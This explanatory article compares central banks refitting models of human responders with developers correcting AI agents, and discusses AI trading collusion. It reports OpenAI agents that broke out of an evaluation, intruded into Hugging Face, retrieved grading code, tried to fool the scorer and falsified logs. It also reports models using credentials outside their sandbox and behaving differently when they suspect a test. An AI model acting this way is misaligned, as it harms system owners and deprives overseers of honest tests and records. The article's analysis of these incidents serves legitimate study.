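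Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. An AI model made these classifications, and the researchers had no time to check them closely. OpenAI describes the agents more simply as trying to find the answers. Many had both aims, but stolen answers would have been of little use to agents that already thought their tasks were impossible.

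Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account of what five agents did on 19 July. Building on other agents' work, they ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The agents tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it or tamper with it. Nothing in the history of the Phillips curve resembles this. A union negotiating wages needs to know where prices are heading, and can find that out from published figures. Even if its members' pay rises with the price index, it has no practical way to change how statisticians calculate the index and would face serious penalties for trying. British banks came closer when they studied the corset for loopholes, but they changed their own business, not the Bank of England's method of counting.

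They also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, all apparently small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. In both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and neither investigation found much sign of attempts to fool people. But refitting depends on accurate records of what responders did.

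The investigation had a related weakness because the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read. They found that its analysis contained errors and was too charitable to the agents, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### A repair that lasted less than a day

OpenAI had already closed this kind of exploit once. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response.

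On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. OpenAI investigated, rebuilt it, blocked the route agents had used to take control of it and erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight an agent reached the public internet by another route, and by that afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI's agents got round the repair in less than a day of testing, while British companies took months to move their borrowing into bills under the corset. The repair failed so quickly because it had closed particular routes but had not changed the model's habit of looking for them.

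OpenAI could read the agents' written reasoning, in which they often said explicitly that they were cheating, whereas central banks such as the Fed have to infer what people expect from surveys and market prices. But OpenAI was not monitoring that reasoning closely enough at the time to stop them. It has since extended automated monitoring to much more of its training and testing, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

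### The limits of evidence from an evaluation

ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the agents' scores were not used to train the research model. The model did not change during the attack, and what the agents learned was in their notes. The incident therefore cannot show whether refitting a reward model works, or how quickly reward hacking spreads during training.

The break-in shows habits that earlier training had encouraged. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not meant to use, and had sometimes earned reward by doing so. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about level, but serious cases, such as improper data sharing, rose sharply.

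The attack is also a poor guide to how often a released model would behave this way. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, let some of them use far more computation than its products allow, and switched off safeguards to measure what they could do. In a later test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into computer systems by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about products, but developers will still need to test new models without their usual safeguards.

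### Improvement between Claude models

Anthropic's recent models give more encouraging evidence about correction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests for which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

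This is the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If we take the figures at face value, Anthropic reduced this behaviour by more than 90% between June and November 2026. By comparison, according to Sargent, Williams and Zha, the Fed took about a decade to correct its beliefs about the Phillips curve.

The difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the model behaves differently when it has that suspicion, then

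measured rate = s × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − s) × rate when it does not

where s is the share of cases in which it suspects one. Suppose that s was also 96% in Anthropic's sandbox, although that was a different test. A measured rate of 3.1% could then mean that the model misbehaves 3.1% of the time whatever it suspects. It could equally mean that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test and does so about 78% of the time when it doesn't (0.04 × 78% ≈ 3.1%). More scenarios of the same kind would make the 3.1% more precise without showing which is true.

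The Lucas critique applies here too. A test measures how a model behaves when it expects to be checked, and that expectation may change when it starts ordinary work, much as producers' expectations changed with monetary policy. Running the tests again on every new model doesn't help if each model recognizes them.

However, a model can mention that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it would have otherwise. OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation, but this did not restrain them because they expected the evaluation to reward flags. The effect of suspicion depends on what the model thinks the test rewards. In an alignment evaluation that is good conduct, so these are the tests where suspicion is most likely to make a model look better than it is.

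A developer can investigate this more directly than an economist can. It can run the same scenario with and without the signs of a test, or give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders want, as Højmark and colleagues did. Simply training the model not to mention its suspicions would be a mistake. The 96% figure would fall, but the model might still behave differently in tests, and the developer would have lost the evidence of it.

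## Central banks facing AI traders

Central banks may soon have to deal with AI responders too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier asks what would happen to central banking if AI agents did much of the trading in financial markets. He presented the paper in August at the Kansas City Fed's yearly meeting for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. His advice is close to the opposite of refitting. If traders understand the central bank better than it understands them, he argues, the bank should stop fine-tuning policy to its estimates of how they will respond and adopt rules that work tolerably well however they respond.

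Brunnermeier calls the policy proposals speculative and deliberately focuses on extreme scenarios. He also says that AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh the risks.

### Asymmetric understanding

Economists usually worry about asymmetric information, where one side knows a fact that the other doesn't. Two bond traders may disagree about whether the Fed will raise interest rates next month because they have seen different data. But both know what a rate rise is and how it would affect bond prices, so either could explain their view to the other.

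Asymmetric understanding is a gap in the ability to predict the other side's behaviour. For Brunnermeier, understanding something, relative to a particular question, means having a model whose answer would stay the same if any further correct detail were added. The question includes the changes under which the answer has to hold. The Phillips curve in Lucas's example fails this test for questions about a new policy. Brunnermeier calls understanding between two parties asymmetric if one understands, in this sense, how the other will respond, while the other's best model of the first is systematically wrong.

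Brunnermeier's main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Both players knew the rules and could see the whole board, so nobody lacked information. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators worked out the point of the move.

A system can be hard to explain without meeting the definition. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, but its effects were stable and it did not adapt to the people prescribing it. An erratic trading program doesn't meet the definition either, because it doesn't understand anyone.

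Brunnermeier says that the Lucas critique poses two problems when AI agents respond to policy. They may adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than people do, making estimated relationships less stable. Economists also can't use Lucas's remedy of modelling how decisions depend on policy, because they can't read an AI agent's aims from its parameters, and its behaviour can shift with a new prompt or further training.

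### How the game turns against the central bank

Monetary policy works largely through markets. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, but much borrowing depends on long-term rates, which traders determine by buying and selling bonds. The bank therefore tells traders how it will react to economic news. Traders combine this with their own information, and long-term rates move, sometimes before the bank acts. The bank also studies bond prices to learn what traders know. Brunnermeier calls this mostly a game of common interest, because each side does better if it understands the other.

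Traders and the central bank can become adversaries when the bank puts its own balance sheet at stake. If it promises to buy bonds to hold down a long-term rate, or to buy its currency to hold up an exchange rate, traders can profit at its expense, as they did against the Bank of England in 1992. Traders are also willing to borrow more when the bank is more predictable, and they can take on so much debt that the bank becomes afraid to raise rates because doing so would cause a financial crisis.

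AI agents could put the central bank at a disadvantage in both games. They can study every speech, set of minutes and decision that the bank has published, while the bank has no comparable record of how they decide. The bank would also learn less from prices, because it would be less sure how strongly the agents respond to news. Suppose that bond prices rise by 2%. If the bank knows that traders move prices by 0.5% for each unit of good news, it can infer that they have four units. If it knows only that the figure is between 0.25% and 1%, they could have two to eight units.

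Brunnermeier suggests that agents that understood the central bank well enough could not only predict a rescue but also arrange their positions to force one. He adds that the bank, like the Go commentators, might realize this only afterwards. The paper gives no example of this. It does cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they showed that agents can exceed their limits, not that they can outwit a central bank.

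### Rules that need less knowledge of the traders

Brunnermeier's first proposal is to replace finely tuned rules with blunt, strict ones. Bank capital requirements illustrate the difference. Suppose a bank needs £8 of its own capital for every £100 of ordinary loans, but only £1.60 for every £100 of assets that the regulator considers a fifth as risky. With £8 it can hold £100 of the loans or £500 of the other assets. If the regulator has underestimated the risk of some asset, banks have a strong reason to find it and buy a lot of it. A flat requirement of £5 per £100 would limit the bank to £160 of any asset. That is too strict for safe assets and too lenient for risky ones, but the regulator no longer has to predict which of its mistakes banks will exploit. Brunnermeier admits that this is "a retreat".

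The reasoning behind this is called max-min, which means choosing the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a fine-tuned rule causes an economic loss of 1 if traders respond as expected and 10 if they don't, while a blunt rule causes a loss of 3 either way. Max-min favors the blunt rule, but a central bank that minimized its average loss would prefer the fine-tuned rule if its estimate of the traders' response was right more than 78% of the time. The case for blunt rules therefore depends on how often refitted estimates would fail against AI traders, and Brunnermeier has no figure for that.

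The paper's formal support is a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do. The contract that guarantees the employer the most pays the employee a fixed share of output. If the share is 20% and the employee could gain £10 by working as expected, they will never choose an option that gains them less, so output must be at least £50 whatever other options they have. This works because the employee gains only when the employer does. Bond traders, however, can profit from a central bank's losses. In 1992 they broke the pound's peg, even though it was a very simple and strict rule.

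Brunnermeier's second proposal is to replace deliberate vagueness with randomness. Central banks have often left it unclear whether they would rescue a failing institution, so that nobody could count on a rescue. AI agents might infer the hidden rule from past decisions, but they can't predict a random choice. Suppose a trader gains 10 if the central bank steps in and loses 15 if it doesn't. A trader who has inferred the bank's rule takes the risk only when help is coming, and gains 10 every time. If the bank instead announces a 50% chance of rescue and lets a random draw decide, a trader who takes the risk loses 2.5 on average.

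The central bank would still need a rough idea of what traders stand to gain and lose, since in this example any chance above 60% makes the bet worthwhile. It would also have to let a large bank fail if the draw came out that way, but Brunnermeier argues in the same paper that central banks can't credibly promise to refuse a rescue.

The third proposal is to split markets into a slow venue for simple orders and a fast one dominated by AI. If AI trading went wrong, regulators could switch off the fast venue while people continued trading on the slow one. This would limit the damage from an unforeseen malfunction. But the split would make markets less liquid in normal times, and it would be hard to stop people on the slow venue from following an AI's advice.

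Finally, a central bank could act directly, by trading long-term bonds or steering credit. It would then rely less on estimates of how traders pass on a change in the short-term rate. Brunnermeier compares this to developing economies with thin bond markets, where central banks use tools such as credit ceilings and accept cruder results. But large bond purchases put the bank's balance sheet at risk, which can itself make its game with traders adversarial.

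Requiring a person to approve large trades would add little control, because that person might not understand them either. It may also be impractical. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden as saying that relying on a human to oversee every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

### Experiments with AI traders

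Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where several AI traders know what an asset is worth. Heavy buying pushes the price up, so the traders all earn more if they all trade cautiously. The traders used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Without communicating, they settled on cautious trading and earned more than competition would normally allow, and prices became less informative.

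They reached this outcome in two ways. In markets with inefficient prices and little random trading by others, they learned to answer large price moves with a spell of aggressive trading that hurt everyone, which deterred each of them from trading aggressively on its own. In other markets, a trader that lost money on an aggressive order through bad luck would stop placing such orders, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and identify it as a self-confirming equilibrium, like the one in Sargent's model of the Fed. The bias against aggressive orders grew when the algorithms forgot old results faster.

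The study is a proof of concept in which every AI trader runs the same algorithm. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) also objects to the word "collusion", which implies a secret agreement that these traders never made.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) proposes a test for collusion that doesn't require finding an agreement. The test copies a running simulation, forces one agent in the copy to deviate from cartel behaviour for one period, and compares how its rival behaves in the two versions. Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, yet the rival did not react to the deviation, and deviating was profitable. In a market with less random trading, the rival did react, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

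Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, some against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that undercut them. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could keep prices high and earn the same profits. But if one firm cut its price, models trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, while models trained against the undercutting rival matched it and made it unprofitable, though only in four of nine training runs. An economist who refitted an economic model to the prices alone would see no difference between these markets until a new policy led some firm to cut its price.

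The type of AI also matters in a simulation of investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), Q-learning investors all withdrew even when the fund was sound, because they had learned from a few bad experiences that staying was dangerous. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund but were unpredictable when its condition was middling. Giving each investor its own imprecise information about the fund made the language models act alike but had no effect on the Q-learners. A central bank that refitted its model to one type of AI would badly misjudge the other.

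Brunnermeier suggests several ways to make collusion harder, and the evidence on them is mixed:

- **Batch auctions** collect orders and clear them together, which slows retaliation. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites evidence that liquidity and pricing improved for smaller companies' shares when Taiwan's stock exchange abandoned such auctions in 2020.
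- **Less detailed market data** would make it harder to see who broke ranks. But *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) warns that restricting information may strengthen collusion between Q-learning algorithms.
- **A variety of AI systems** should make coordination harder. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), however, groups of sellers that ran on different language models were not always less prone to collude.

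### Whether the responder has to be an AI

The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, replied to the paper at the symposium. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether the contest will be between humans and AI, or between people with AI on both sides. He also doubts that humans are easier to explain than AI. Regulators already cope with traders they can't understand by requiring capital and collateral and by limiting debt. A collateral requirement protects a lender even if nobody knows why the trader made the bet, so existing tools share the main advantage of Brunnermeier's blunt rules.

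Rajan suggests the greatest danger may be AI traders all acting alike, as investors did in 1987, when many used strategies that automatically sold shares as prices fell. To see how similar AI models are, Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" and got three different poems, but the models might still all sell the same bonds. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Fed governor Michael Barr is concerned about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data.

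Rajan concluded that policy changes need more experience and debate. Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, found central bankers there more interested in more immediate problems. They may be growing more concerned about AI, though. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

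Brunnermeier's paper shows only that refitting might fail against AI traders. The conclusion follows if the traders understand the central bank and it cannot understand them, but the experiments don't show that. A Q-learner that withdraws from a sound fund understands very little, and its behaviour doesn't meet Brunnermeier's definition of asymmetric understanding. GPT-5.5, one of the more capable models that Tran and Yu tested, traded almost exactly as expected under competition. There is better evidence that whether refitting works depends on who responds in the simulations where different AI systems responded differently to the same conditions, and in the events of 1992, when the traders were human.

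Blunt rules would not solve every problem that AI creates for central banks. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* describes work by economists at the Bank for International Settlements on how the AI boom affects supply and demand. The boom may be shifting the natural rates of interest and unemployment, which central banks can only estimate. Those estimates can go wrong even if nobody is gaming the central bank, and refitting is still the obvious way to improve them.

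AI traders might be easier to study than human ones. A regulator could copy a trading agent and watch how the copies react to a rate rise, as Tran and Yu did in their simulations. The Bank of England could not do this with the currency traders of 1992. The regulator would need access to the systems firms actually use, and would have to repeat the test whenever a firm retrained one. The agent might also infer that it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 often does.
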